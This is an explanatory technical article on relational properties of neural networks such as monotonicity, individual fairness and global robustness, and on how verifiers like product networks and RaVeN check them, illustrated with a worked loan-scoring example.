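# Relational properties of neural networks: monotonicity, individual fairness and consistency under semantic transformation

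## What is a relational property of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose constants come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. A bank can use one to rate loan applications, and a car can use one to find pedestrians in camera images. A relational property of a network is a requirement on how its outputs for two or more inputs compare. For example, a higher income must not lower a credit score, changing an applicant's recorded sex must not change the decision, and turning an image by a few degrees must not change its label. The income requirement is an example of monotonicity, which regulators impose in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, as Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*.

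People compare a network's outputs because they often cannot say what a single output should be. Seshia, Desai and colleagues wrote in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that when a network imitates human perception, a formal specification of the task is very hard, if not impossible, to write. Seshia gave an example on a slide in a later talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (2021): how do you specify "a car"? Similarly, nobody has a formula for the credit score an applicant deserves, but most people would agree that of two otherwise identical applicants, the one who earns more should not get the lower score.

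### Networks and verifiers

A network takes a list of numbers, the input vector x, and returns another list, f(x). For a loan application the input might hold income and debt; for a grey image it holds the brightness of every pixel. The computation runs through layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by trained weights, adds trained constants, and passes each result through an activation function. The activation function in most of what follows is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

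ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A network built this way is piecewise linear, which means that it behaves like a weighted sum within each region of inputs, and the weights change at the borders between regions. In classification, each output is the score of one class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score, written argmax f(x).

Although no human wrote its constants, a trained network follows a precise sequence of instructions, and for that reason formal methods apply to it in principle as they do to programs, a point *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes at the outset. A test covers one input. Verification covers every input in some region, and its usual form pairs a condition P on inputs with a condition Q on outputs:

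for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, has requirements of this form. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* how its network reads five measurements about a nearby aircraft and returns one of five advisories. One requirement is that when the aircraft is straight ahead and approaching (P), the advisory must not be "clear of conflict" (Q). A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample, an input that meets P and breaks Q, or proves that none exists.

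A verifier must be sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved. It may also be complete, meaning it always determines whether the property holds. Completeness takes a lot of computation, and Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues reported in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) that complete methods had not scaled past a few thousand parameters, while incomplete ones handled several hundred thousand. Verifiers have since scaled further, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports difficulty with networks of more than a few million neurons.

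An incomplete verifier can fail to prove a property that is true. For example, let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, so that y is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each term bounds both terms between 0 and 1, and therefore bounds y between −1 and 1. It cannot confirm that y stays below 0.5, so it returns "unknown", which is sound but unhelpful.

### Local robustness: one input and a known answer

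Local robustness is the property that verification researchers have studied most. It requires that all inputs within a fixed distance of one given input get the same class as that input. Write x₀ for the given input, say a photograph of a stop sign, c for its class, and ε for the permitted distance:

for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then argmax f(x) = c

The bars stand for a distance, such as the largest change to any single pixel. In practice, x₀ usually comes from a labelled dataset and the network classifies it correctly, so c is also its correct label.

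A single run of the network can refute local robustness, although the property sounds relational because it compares x with x₀. It fails if the network assigns any image within the permitted distance to a class other than c. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, trace this to the fixed reference point, which supplies the required class before the search begins. The output condition therefore involves only f(x) and a constant, so local robustness fits the P-and-Q form exactly.

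Checking only small regions around known inputs is convenient, but Boetius and Leue stress that they cover the input space sparsely. A proof about these regions gives no guarantee for an applicant who resembles nobody in the dataset.

### Two inputs and no known answer

Take an invented loan model with three features: income i and debt d, both in thousands of euros, and years in the current job, y. The network has two outputs. The "refuse" score is always 25, and the "approve" score is

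i − d + 2y − 3 · ReLU(i − 45)

All three features are non-negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the formula is a network with one layer of four ReLU units. Each extra thousand of income adds a point up to 45,000. Above that, it still adds a point through the income term, but the last term subtracts three, for a net loss of two. Training can produce a kink like this if, for example, the few high earners in the data happened to default.

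| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Approve score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 44 | 20 | 3 | 30 | approved |
| Ben | 50 | 20 | 3 | 21 | refused |

A reviewer who read only Ada's file would see an ordinary approval. A cautious lender might well refuse Ben, who owes two fifths of a year's income and has not been in his job long. The reviewer can see the fault only by comparing the two files. Ben earns more than Ada, matches her in everything else, and gets the worse decision. Their files form a counterexample pair, two inputs that together violate a relational property even though neither output need be wrong on its own.

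The pair also doesn't determine which decision to change, since the lender could remove this violation by either approving Ben or refusing Ada. In local robustness, c determines which decision to change.

Relational properties share a general form:

for all x and x′ in the domain D: if R(x, x′), then S(f(x), f(x′))

R says which inputs to compare and S says how their outputs must then stand to each other.

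| Property | R: the two inputs | S: the two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in income | x′ has at least the income of x and equals x in every other feature | the approve score for x′ is at least that for x |
| Individual fairness | x and x′ are within a set distance under a measure of how alike two people are | the decisions are the same, or the scores nearly so |
| Invariance under rotation | x′ is x turned by at most ten degrees | the predicted classes are the same |

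Local robustness is the special case in which R fixes one of the two inputs to x₀. Some requirements need S to depend on the inputs as well as the outputs. Lipschitz continuity, for example, requires the outputs to differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. Boetius and Leue define their relations broadly enough to allow such an S.

A designer has to choose R, S and D, and whether the property holds depends on that choice. With the same weights, the loan model is monotonic in income on the domain of incomes up to 45,000 but not on incomes up to 200,000. The choice of S matters as much. Suppose two debt-free applicants each have three years in the job and earn 46,000 and 47,000. The higher earner has the lower approve score, 47 against 49, but both get the loan. They are therefore a counterexample pair if S compares scores, but not if S compares decisions.

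Wurm gives a case in which the most natural S, exact equality of outputs, is a mistake. Non-interference, a requirement from computer security, holds when any two inputs with the same public part get exactly the same output, even if their secret parts differ. Wurm argues that any correlation between the secret and the rest of the training data will make the trained network violate this requirement, though usually by too little to matter in practice. Practitioners want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret, so they have to specify how much dependence counts as appreciable.

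Relational properties constrain a network's consistency but not its accuracy, which has to be tested separately. For example, a network that refuses everyone is monotonic, individually fair and invariant under rotation, because equal outputs satisfy every S in the table. A designer also cannot avoid choosing R by requiring the same class for every pair of close inputs, because that requirement rules out all useful classifiers.

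### Hyperproperties and 2-safety

Requirements of this kind arose early in computer security. A program that handles a password must not let the password influence what an outsider sees, and checking this means comparing runs with different passwords, because a single run cannot show it. Clarkson and Schneider (2008) gave the general theory in *Hyperproperties*. A trace is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one run. They define a property as a set of permitted traces, which a system satisfies when every one of its traces belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, and a system satisfies it when the set of all its traces is one of those permitted sets.

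For the networks described here, a trace is an input followed by an output. Clarkson and Schneider treat programs of this kind separately, using the term "relational hyperproperties". A network's set of traces is the set of all its pairs (x, f(x)). Local robustness is a property in their sense because it can be stated as a set of forbidden pairs, those in which x is close to x₀ and the output ranks a class other than c highest.

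No such list can capture monotonicity. A network that gives every applicant the score 10 is monotonic, so a list of permitted pairs would have to include every applicant paired with 10. The same is true of every other score, so the list would have to include every possible pair. Every network would then pass, including the loan model that treated Ben worse than Ada.

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation shows up in at most k traces and no further traces can repair it. They credit the case of two to Terauchi and Aiken, who had described it informally as a "property that can be refuted by observing two finite traces". Monotonicity is 2-safety because Ada's and Ben's results are enough to show a violation, whatever happens to other applicants. A bound on a system's average response time over all its runs is a hyperproperty but not k-safety, because enough fast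 runs can always offset any handful of slow ones.

Ordinary verification tools can handle 2-safety properties. Clarkson and Schneider proved that a k-safety requirement on one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side, which is the idea behind the product network. Seshia and colleagues expected 2-safety properties of networks to be, in theory, not much harder to verify than single-run ones, and Wurm's results confirm this for ReLU networks. Checking monotonicity in one feature and checking that a flipped protected attribute leaves the class unchanged are both co-NP-complete. This means that a violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method settles every case quickly. Checking that outputs stay within fixed bounds, a single-run property, has the same worst-case complexity. Wurm adds that the specifications still differ and are written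 over different data.

The word "hyperproperty" has taken on a looser meaning in the literature on neural networks. Cordeiro and colleagues apply it to guarantees that hold for any input, as opposed to only inputs near the data. This usage describes which inputs a requirement covers rather than how many runs it compares. For example, "no applicant's score is ever negative" covers the whole domain, but it is an ordinary property in Clarkson and Schneider's stricter sense because a single applicant with a negative score refutes it.

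### The 2018 classification

Seshia and colleagues applied these ideas to deep networks in a 2018 survey. They grouped the requirements they found in the literature by meaning, under headings that included robustness, fairness, test coverage and the correctness of the training algorithm. For each requirement, they then asked whether a single trace could show a violation.

Their statement of monotonicity uses a loan example. If applicant A earns strictly more than applicant B, "all else being equal", one might expect A to get the loan if B did. The formula is more general:

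for all x₁ and x₂: if x₁ ⪯ x₂, then f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂)

The ⪯ on the left ranks inputs, and the one on the right ranks outputs. The condition "all else being equal" is in the prose but not in the formula, so the designer must build it into the ranking of applicants they supply.

One definition of semantic invariance divides the inputs into classes of equivalent inputs and requires the same output throughout each class. For example, a network that detects cars should give the same answer wherever the car is in the picture and however large it appears. This definition assumes that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Rotations of at most ten degrees break this assumption, since eighteen ten-degree turns in the same direction put the image upside down. A designer who wants invariance under small rotations only needs to state the property over pairs of inputs.

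The survey describes three kinds of fairness. Individual fairness requires that similar inputs get similar outputs. Demographic parity applies to whole populations and requires that the probability of a given output not depend on the sensitive attribute. Counterfactual fairness uses a causal model and requires that a person get the same decision in the actual world and in one where the sensitive attribute had been different. Even the meaning of counterfactual fairness depends on the choice of R. Wurm's version flips the attribute without using a causal model, so nothing else about the person changes with it.

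Seshia and colleagues class robustness around a fixed input as a trace property, and semantic invariance, monotonicity and robustness over all inputs as 2-safety properties. They call fairness a probabilistic hyperproperty. That description suits demographic parity, which no single pair of applicants can refute, but it fits individual fairness badly. Under their own definition, two similar people with clearly different outcomes are enough to refute individual fairness, and no probability is involved. Individual fairness therefore belongs with monotonicity among the 2-safety properties.

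They also remarked that "surprisingly little" had been written about formal specification for deep networks, especially about properties specific to them. Researchers have written a good deal since, but the field's focus has hardly changed. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) still describes it as centred on robustness and in urgent need of more expressive specification languages. VNN-LIB, the standard language for querying verifiers, reflects this lag. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input and one output, so a query could not directly mention both Ada and Ben. Users worked around this by merging copies of the network into one file, which meant they verified a different file from the one they deployed. Version 2.0, whose theoretical foundations the same paper sets out, allows a query to apply the same network several times.

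## Why can the requirement not simply be imposed on all pairs of close inputs?

Local robustness compares every nearby input with one fixed input x₀. The obvious way to extend it to a whole domain D is to let both inputs vary:

for all x and x′ in D: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then argmax f(x) = argmax f(x′)

Imposing the requirement on all pairs of close inputs gives the strictest form of global robustness. On a domain without gaps, a classifier meets it only if it gives every input the same class. This obstacle is logical, so better training cannot remove it. *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) defines global robustness this way and calls it "almost impossible", but on the grounds that most networks have adversarial examples, inputs that a tiny change pushes into a wrong class. That explanation suggests, incorrectly, that better training might solve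 the problem.

### A chain of short steps

Let D be the interval from 0 to 1, perhaps a rescaled income, and let ε be 0.1. The inputs 0 and 0.1 are close enough that they must share a class, as must 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1. The poorest and richest applicants must therefore get the same decision. Every other input lies within 0.1 of one of these eleven points, so it must get that decision too. A network that refuses below 0.5 and approves from 0.5 upwards violates the requirement on the pair 0.49 and 0.51, and a network with a different cut-off violates it on a pair on either side of that cut-off.

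A smaller ε only means that the chain needs more steps. If the straight line between inputs a and b lies inside D, it can be divided into n equal steps, where n is at least ‖a − b‖/ε. Each step is then short enough for the requirement to apply, so its two endpoints must have the same class, and therefore so must a and b.

If D has a more awkward shape, let S be the set of inputs in D that can be reached from a in steps of at most ε. Any input in D within ε of a member of S is also in S, because it can be reached with one more step. A gap would therefore separate S from any remaining inputs in D. A connected domain has no such gap, so S is all of D.

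Digital images don't quite form a connected domain, since each pixel takes one of 256 brightness levels. The chain argument still works if ε is at least one level. With a smaller ε, each image is close only to itself, so every network satisfies the requirement.

Local robustness avoids the problem because its reference inputs are few and far apart. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if a network is locally robust with radius ε at each of a set of inputs, then any two of them with different classes lie more than 2ε apart, so the network can change its answer between them.

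Some relational properties avoid the chain problem. Monotonicity requires an inequality, so a chain of rising incomes shows only that the last score is at least as high as the first. Requiring the same decision when only a protected attribute changes also avoids it, because the only possible chain goes back and forth between the same two files. The problem does arise when individual fairness also tolerates small differences in other attributes. A woman earning 30,000 must then get the same decision as a man earning 30,100, who must get the same decision as a woman earning 30,200, and so on across every income.

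Boetius and Leue conclude that a global specification must either allow small changes in the scores or treat inputs near the decision boundary specially, and researchers have tried both.

### Bounding the change in scores

*Reluplex* (2017), which presented an early complete verifier for ReLU networks, mentions global robustness briefly and reports proofs only for small networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, then gave a definition that limits how far each score may move. With ε for the input distance and δ for the permitted change, it reads:

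for all x and x′ in D: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| < δ for every class i

A chain of close inputs no longer forces the network to make the same decision on all of them, because small changes in the scores can add up along the chain. Suppose the approve score is x and the refuse score is 1 − x. A step of 0.1 in x moves each score by 0.1, so the network meets the requirement with δ = 0.2, yet it still switches from refusal to approval at x = 0.5. Dwork's randomised decisions for individual fairness similarly let the probability of approval change gradually.

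However, the applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 still get opposite decisions. The decision is guaranteed to stay the same only where the highest score exceeds every other by at least 2δ. Within distance ε, that score falls by less than δ and any other rises by less than δ, so it remains the highest. In the example, this guarantee covers applicants at 0.3 or below and at 0.7 or above.

Someone also has to choose δ, and whether a network passes can depend on that choice. Katz and colleagues tested a local version of the definition on one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs, with a radius of 0.018. Two inputs failed when the scores could change by up to 0.01, one failed at 0.02, and none failed at 0.03. A fixed δ also favors networks with small scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves all decisions the same but makes every change in score ten times smaller, so a network that failed may now pass.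 The leads shrink too, so the 2δ guarantee protects fewer applicants.

Global robustness also took more computation to verify. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen, so they recommended the local version for the time being. Newer tools, including the verifier in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), still target the global definition.

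### Flagging inputs near a boundary

Leino and colleagues give the network an extra output, written ⊥, which means "too close to call". Let F(x) be the network's answer, either a class or ⊥. Their definition is:

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(x′), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥

On the interval, a network can refuse applicants below 0.45, flag those from 0.45 to 0.55, and approve those above 0.55, so every refused applicant is more than 0.1 away from every approved one. Any chain of close inputs from a refused applicant to an approved one must pass through the flagged band, where the requirement does not apply.

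Their construction, the GloRo Net, builds the band into the network. For each class i it needs a number Kᵢ, an upper bound on how much that class's score can change per unit of input distance. If class j has the highest score, the flag's score at radius r is

the largest value, over all other classes i, of fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · r

This is the best a rival could do if, within distance r, its score rose as fast as possible and the winner's fell as fast as possible. If the winner's score is still higher than the flag's, no input within r can have a different class.

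For global robustness at distance ε, they set r to ε/2. Two inputs at most ε apart have a midpoint within ε/2 of each, so if neither input is flagged, both must share the midpoint's class. With the scores x and 1 − x, both bounds are 1 and r is 0.05. At 0.52, the flag's score is 0.58, higher than the approve score of 0.52, so the input is flagged. At 0.6, the flag's score is only 0.5, lower than the approve score of 0.6, so the applicant gets the loan. The flagged band runs from 0.45 to 0.55, as above.

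The guarantee holds by construction for every input, with no search for counterexamples. But a network that flags everything also satisfies the definition, as Leino and colleagues note, so they report how many test inputs their network both classifies correctly and certifies. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network classified 85.7% correctly and theirs 77.0%, with 58.4% both correct and certified at a radius of 36/255. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 95.7% were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.3, but only 62.8% at 1.58. The repair thus lowers accuracy and leaves some inputs flagged, which in a bank somebody would have to decide by hand.

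Boetius and Leue see the flag as an advantage for some applications because it lets a network be unreliable on pure noise unlike any real input. Leino and colleagues hope that training will push the flagged band into regions with no real inputs, but their certified accuracies suggest that much of the band still covers real images.

### Comparing only within categories

Some features have natural gaps. An applicant is salaried or self-employed, with nothing in between. A designer can therefore restrict the comparison to inputs that agree on all such categorical features:

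for all x and x′ in D: if x and x′ have the same categorical features and their numerical features are within ε, then argmax f(x) = argmax f(x′)

In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) say that two earlier fairness verifiers, CertiFair and Fairify, rely on a partition of this kind. They object that the partition does not allow two classes to differ only in continuous features.

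A chain of small steps in income still links all the salaried applicants, so they must all get the same decision. The same goes for the self-employed. The network can approve one group and refuse the other, but it cannot use income at all. The partition also lets violations through, because it never compares two people in different groups, however alike they are otherwise. The partition works when every feature is categorical, or when the numerical ones take only a few widely spaced values.

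### Demanding agreement only where the network is confident

A classifier usually converts its scores into numbers that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

pᵢ = e^fᵢ(x) / (e^f₁(x) + … + e^fₙ(x))

The largest of these is the network's confidence, conf f(x). With two classes, it equals 1/(1 + e^−m), where m is the winning class's lead over the other. Confidence is 0.5 at a tie (m = 0) and grows with m.

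Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, used this in detecting malicious websites and spam accounts. If their classifier rates an item malicious with a probability of, say, at least 0.98, then changing features that an attacker can alter cheaply must not make it benign. Below that level, cheap features may still tip the balance. Their classifiers were sets of logic rules. Athavale and colleagues took the idea to neural networks:

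for all x and x′ in D: if R(x, x′) and conf f(x) > κ, then argmax f(x) = argmax f(x′)

The same formula expresses either robustness or fairness, depending on R. For robustness, R holds when each feature of x′ is within its own tolerance of the same feature of x. Two different categorical values count as a distance of 1. For fairness, R holds when the protected attributes differ and every other feature is within its tolerance, which for categorical features means that the values are equal.

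To see how this stops the chain, let the scores be 10x for approval and 10(1 − x) for refusal, with κ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The network is confident only when x is above about 0.61 or below about 0.39. Every neighbour of such an input is on the same side of 0.5 as the input, so the network passes. Applicants near 0.5 get no protection, which the designer has to accept, as with the flag.

Athavale and colleagues tested the definition on four public datasets, training one ReLU network of up to 50 neurons on each. The networks predicted whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk (German Credit, 1,000 borrowers, accuracy 0.71), whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult, 0.77), whether someone will pass the bar exam (Law School, 0.94) and a defendant's risk of reoffending (COMPAS, 0.74). To verify the networks, the researchers joined two copies of each into a product network and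 approximated softmax with straight-line segments.

For robustness on German Credit, they tried input distances from 0.001 to 1.0 and confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. They found counterexample pairs at thresholds below 0.7 and obtained proofs above 0.75, even for the larger distances. A binary search took 45 seconds to find the lowest safe threshold, which was 0.75 to the nearest 0.05. On the other three datasets, they report robustness for confidence values above 0.5, and each proof took 50 seconds or less.

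Those last results look better than they are. In a network with two outputs, such as the ones for Adult and Law School, every prediction except an exact tie has a confidence above 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore almost the same as the strict requirement, and a network can meet it only by ignoring its numerical features or by producing exact ties over a whole band of inputs. Thresholds slightly above 0.5 are only a little less restrictive. The Adult network may well be close to constant. Its accuracy is 0.77, and predicting an income of $50,000 or less for everyone would be nearly as accurate, because about three quarters of the people in that dataset are in that group.

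The fairness results are more varied.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 min |

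The two proofs for German Credit are the strongest, because with two outputs, a threshold of 0.5 excludes only ties. They show that changing only the recorded gender or only the recorded age never changes the network's decision. Athavale and colleagues found counterexamples for COMPAS and gender at every threshold. The COMPAS network can be both robust and unfair, because a robustness query with a tolerance below 1 never compares two people of different ethnicities.

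The row for ethnicity at 0.99 does not settle whether the network is fair at that threshold. With COMPAS's three outputs, the approximation of softmax can be off by about 0.171, and when the researchers ran the real network on the counterexample, its confidence was 0.969. They conclude that the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but the range between is undecided. A proof at 0.999 covers only defendants for whom the network's confidence is very high, and the table does not show how many there are. There should be few, since the network is right 74% of the time.

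Other work also searches for the threshold instead of fixing it in advance. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) applies a binary search over κ to networks made of logic gates, for both fairness and robustness. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) seek a classifier's "minimal globally robust bound" by tightening upper and lower limits on it. After three hours, the limits were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for an earlier tool.

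### Passing by never being confident

A network can satisfy the confidence condition by lowering its confidence without changing any decision. With the earlier scores 10x and 10(1 − x) and κ lowered to 0.8, the applicant at 0.58 is approved with a confidence of 0.83 and the one at 0.49 is refused. They are within 0.1 of each other, so they form a counterexample pair. Dividing both scores by ten leaves every decision the same, but confidence at 0.58 drops to 0.54, and even at the ends of the interval it reaches only 0.73. Confidence never exceeds 0.8, so the condition never applies. A verifier would correctly report a proof, although one applicant is still approved and the other refused.

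The same trick works on any ReLU network with a bounded domain. Let M be the largest lead in score that any class has over the runner-up. Confidence never exceeds 1/(1 + e^−M), whatever the number of classes, so for κ above 0.5, dividing all scores by M/ln(κ/(1 − κ)) or more keeps confidence at or below κ. Engineers often rescale scores this way for a legitimate reason, to make an overconfident network's probabilities more realistic.

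Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that low-confidence networks can be "vacuously safe". They argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, because it is miscalibrated (its confidence doesn't match how often it is right). They leave calibration to a separate research field.

Calibration helps less than this reply suggests. A perfectly calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, which for German Credit would be 0.71. The robustness proof only starts to apply at a confidence of 0.75, so it might not cover any applicant even if the network were perfectly calibrated. The Law School network has an accuracy of 0.94, so its average confidence would be above the threshold if it were perfectly calibrated.

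What would exclude empty proofs is a second requirement, that confident inputs exist:

for every class c, there is an x in D with argmax f(x) = c and conf f(x) > κ

One run per class on a suitable input, perhaps from the test data, is enough to confirm this. But the condition holds even if the network is confident about only one applicant in each class, and a bank would want more. A stronger condition sets a minimum coverage, such as confidence above κ for at least 80% of held-out applicants in each class. Coverage is a statistical measurement on a sample, while the proof applies to all inputs, so a report should state both.

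A network can't meet both requirements just by rescaling its scores. Dividing the scores lowers coverage, and multiplying them makes the robustness requirement apply to inputs nearer the boundary, where the counterexample pairs are. A network can satisfy both only if most applicants are some distance from the boundary.

A successor definition relaxes the requirement further. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, demand agreement only if the network is confident about both inputs:

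for all x and x′ in D: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf f(x) > κ and conf f(x′) > κ, then argmax f(x) = argmax f(x′)

They give the example of a dog photograph that the network labels "dog" with 95% confidence and, after a few pixels change, "cat" with 60%. At a threshold of 80%, the 2024 definition counts this as a violation but the new one doesn't. They reason that a careful operator would reject any answer below 80% anyway. With the scores 10x and 10(1 − x), the pair 0.58 and 0.49 stops being a counterexample at κ = 0.8, because the network's confidence for the second applicant is below κ. If ⊥ stands for every answer with a confidence of κ or less, the new definition is the same as that of Leino and colleagues, with the flag set by confidence. Somebody must therefore deal with the rejected cases here too.

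The relaxed property can be proved where attempts to verify the older one gave no result. Athavale and colleagues tested a network with 500 ReLU units that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings. They proved the new property in about 11 seconds for ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.9, while the same tool reached no verdict on the 2024 property within two hours. At κ = 0.6, the tool found a real counterexample to the new property.

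A network can still satisfy the new definition vacuously if no input reaches the required confidence, and the 2026 paper acknowledges this "inherent risk of vacuous guarantees". As a partial safeguard, the tool runs the network on the centre points of the regions it examines and checks whether any of them reaches that confidence. It found such inputs for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may not apply to any input.

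## How does a verifier reason about two runs at once?

An ordinary verifier searches for a single input on which a network breaks a requirement, but a relational property can only fail on a pair of inputs. The usual solution is to combine two copies of the network into one larger network, called the product network. Its input contains the features of both applicants and its output contains both results, so a requirement on pairs becomes a requirement on single inputs. The product network needs no training, because both copies keep the original weights. Computer scientists call this technique self-composition.

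### Generating the pairs and scoring the results

A product network accepts any two applicants, but a relational property applies only to the pairs that R allows. The simplest verifiers describe the permitted inputs as a box, with a lower and upper limit for each input number. A box cannot express the condition that the second applicant earns at least as much as the first.

Boetius and Leue avoid this problem with two small auxiliary networks. A generator maps each point of a box to a pair of inputs that satisfies R. A scorer takes both inputs and both outputs and returns a number that is zero or more exactly when S holds. The designer sets the weights of these two networks by hand, so they express R and S exactly.

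For the loan model, the generator can read two incomes a and b, one debt d and one number of years y. It returns two applicants:

lower earner: (min(a, b), d, y)

higher earner: (max(a, b), d, y)

ReLU units can compute both incomes, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The scorer subtracts the lower earner's approve score from the higher earner's. For a = 50, b = 44, d = 20 and y = 3, the generator produces Ada and Ben, the two copies return 30 and 21, and the scorer returns −9. The generator, the two copies and the scorer together form one network with four inputs and one output. The loan model is monotonic in income exactly when that output is never negative in the box, which an ordinary verifier can check.

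Other properties need only a different generator and scorer. For the version of global robustness that limits changes in the scores, the generator takes an input and a small shift, and returns the input with and without the shift. The scorer subtracts the largest change in any score from the permitted change. A scorer can also express "or" as a maximum and "and" as a minimum, which is enough for the definition by Leino and colleagues that flags inputs near a boundary. If a protected attribute has five values, the generator produces five versions of an applicant's file, one for each value, and the product network has five copies.

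A verifier checks whatever pairs the generator produces, so a condition missing from the generator changes the property. Boetius and Leue's monotonicity example orders the two inputs on the chosen feature but omits the condition that their other features match. For the loan model, an applicant with an income of 41,000 and a debt of 100,000 would have to score at least as high as one with an income of 40,000 and no debt. Any two applicants with the same income would need the same score, because the requirement would apply to them in both directions, so a network could pass only if its score depended on income alone. The generator above avoids this by giving both applicants the same debt and years.

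The method works with any verifier that accepts networks whose paths branch and merge. Boetius and Leue named α,β-CROWN, which already accepted such networks in 2023, but left experiments to future work. VNN-LIB 2.0 has since made part of the construction unnecessary because its queries can apply the same network twice.

### Why separate bounds are too loose

In principle, a complete verifier could settle any such question about a ReLU network. But each ReLU unit is either on (its input is positive) or off, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and its product network has up to 4ⁿ. Larger networks therefore need incomplete methods, which calculate a range for each neuron's value instead of trying every pattern. These methods lose a lot of precision if they treat the two copies separately.

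Suppose a network has a single neuron, ReLU(2x − 1), and is run on two inputs x and x′ that lie between 0 and 1 and are at most 0.1 apart. For each input, the value before the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting one output range from the other puts the difference between the outputs in [−1, 1]. This calculation doesn't use the distance between the inputs, so it would give the same range even if x and x′ were equal.

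The verifier can instead track the difference between the two copies, which starts in [−0.1, 0.1]. Multiplying by 2 doubles it, and the −1 cancels because it appears in both copies, so the difference before the ReLU lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.2. This bound is exact, since the inputs 1 and 0.9 give outputs of 1 and 0.8. Tracking the difference therefore proves a requirement that outputs differ by at most 0.3, which separate bounds leave undecided.

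### Tracking the difference through every layer

*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) introduces RaVeN, a verifier built on this idea. RaVeN first runs an ordinary analysis on each copy to get a range for every neuron. Then, layer by layer, it bounds the difference between the two copies of each neuron.

Layers of weighted sums are easy to handle, because subtracting one copy's values from the other's cancels the added constants and leaves the weights applied to the differences. At a ReLU, the bounds on the difference depend on what the verifier has already established about the neuron's inputs, u in the first copy and v in the second.

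| Established about u and v | ReLU(u) − ReLU(v) |
|---|---|
| Both are at most 0 | exactly 0 |
| Both are at least 0 | exactly u − v |
| u is at least 0, v at most 0 | exactly u |
| u is at most 0, v at least 0 | exactly −v |
| Signs unknown, but u ≥ v | between 0 and u − v |
| Signs unknown, but u ≤ v | between u − v and 0 |

Often the verifier cannot tell which of u and v is larger. Suppose it knows only that d = u − v lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. RaVeN then uses two straight lines as bounds:

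l · (h − d)/(h − l) ≤ ReLU(u) − ReLU(v) ≤ h · (d − l)/(h − l)

In the one-neuron example, l is −0.2 and h is 0.2, so the lines are d/2 − 0.1 and d/2 + 0.1. They are exact at the ends of the range but loose in the middle. At d = 0, the true difference is 0, but the lines allow any value from −0.1 to 0.1. Such errors can build up from layer to layer.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* points out that RaVeN took this pair of lines from earlier work. Wang, Huang and Zhu used it in 2022 for global robustness, in an encoding they called an interleaving twin-network encoding. Their encoding connects the two copies through the differences between matching neurons, whereas a plain product network connects them only through the inputs and the final comparison.

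For the loan model, the table is enough to prove monotonicity when incomes are 45,000 or less. Suppose the second applicant earns t more than the first, with the same debt and years. The model's one troublesome unit, ReLU(i − 45), has an input of at most 0 in both copies, so its difference is exactly 0 and the score rises by t. Bounding the two scores separately would not prove this. Even with debt and years fixed, each score can vary by 45 points, so the separate bounds show only that the difference is between −45 and 45.

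RaVeN also stores each bound as a formula in terms of earlier neurons. Substituting these formulas back towards the input often gives tighter numerical bounds. When there are several bounds for the same difference, RaVeN keeps the tightest. It then passes the constraints from all layers to an optimisation solver, which searches for the worst case they allow.

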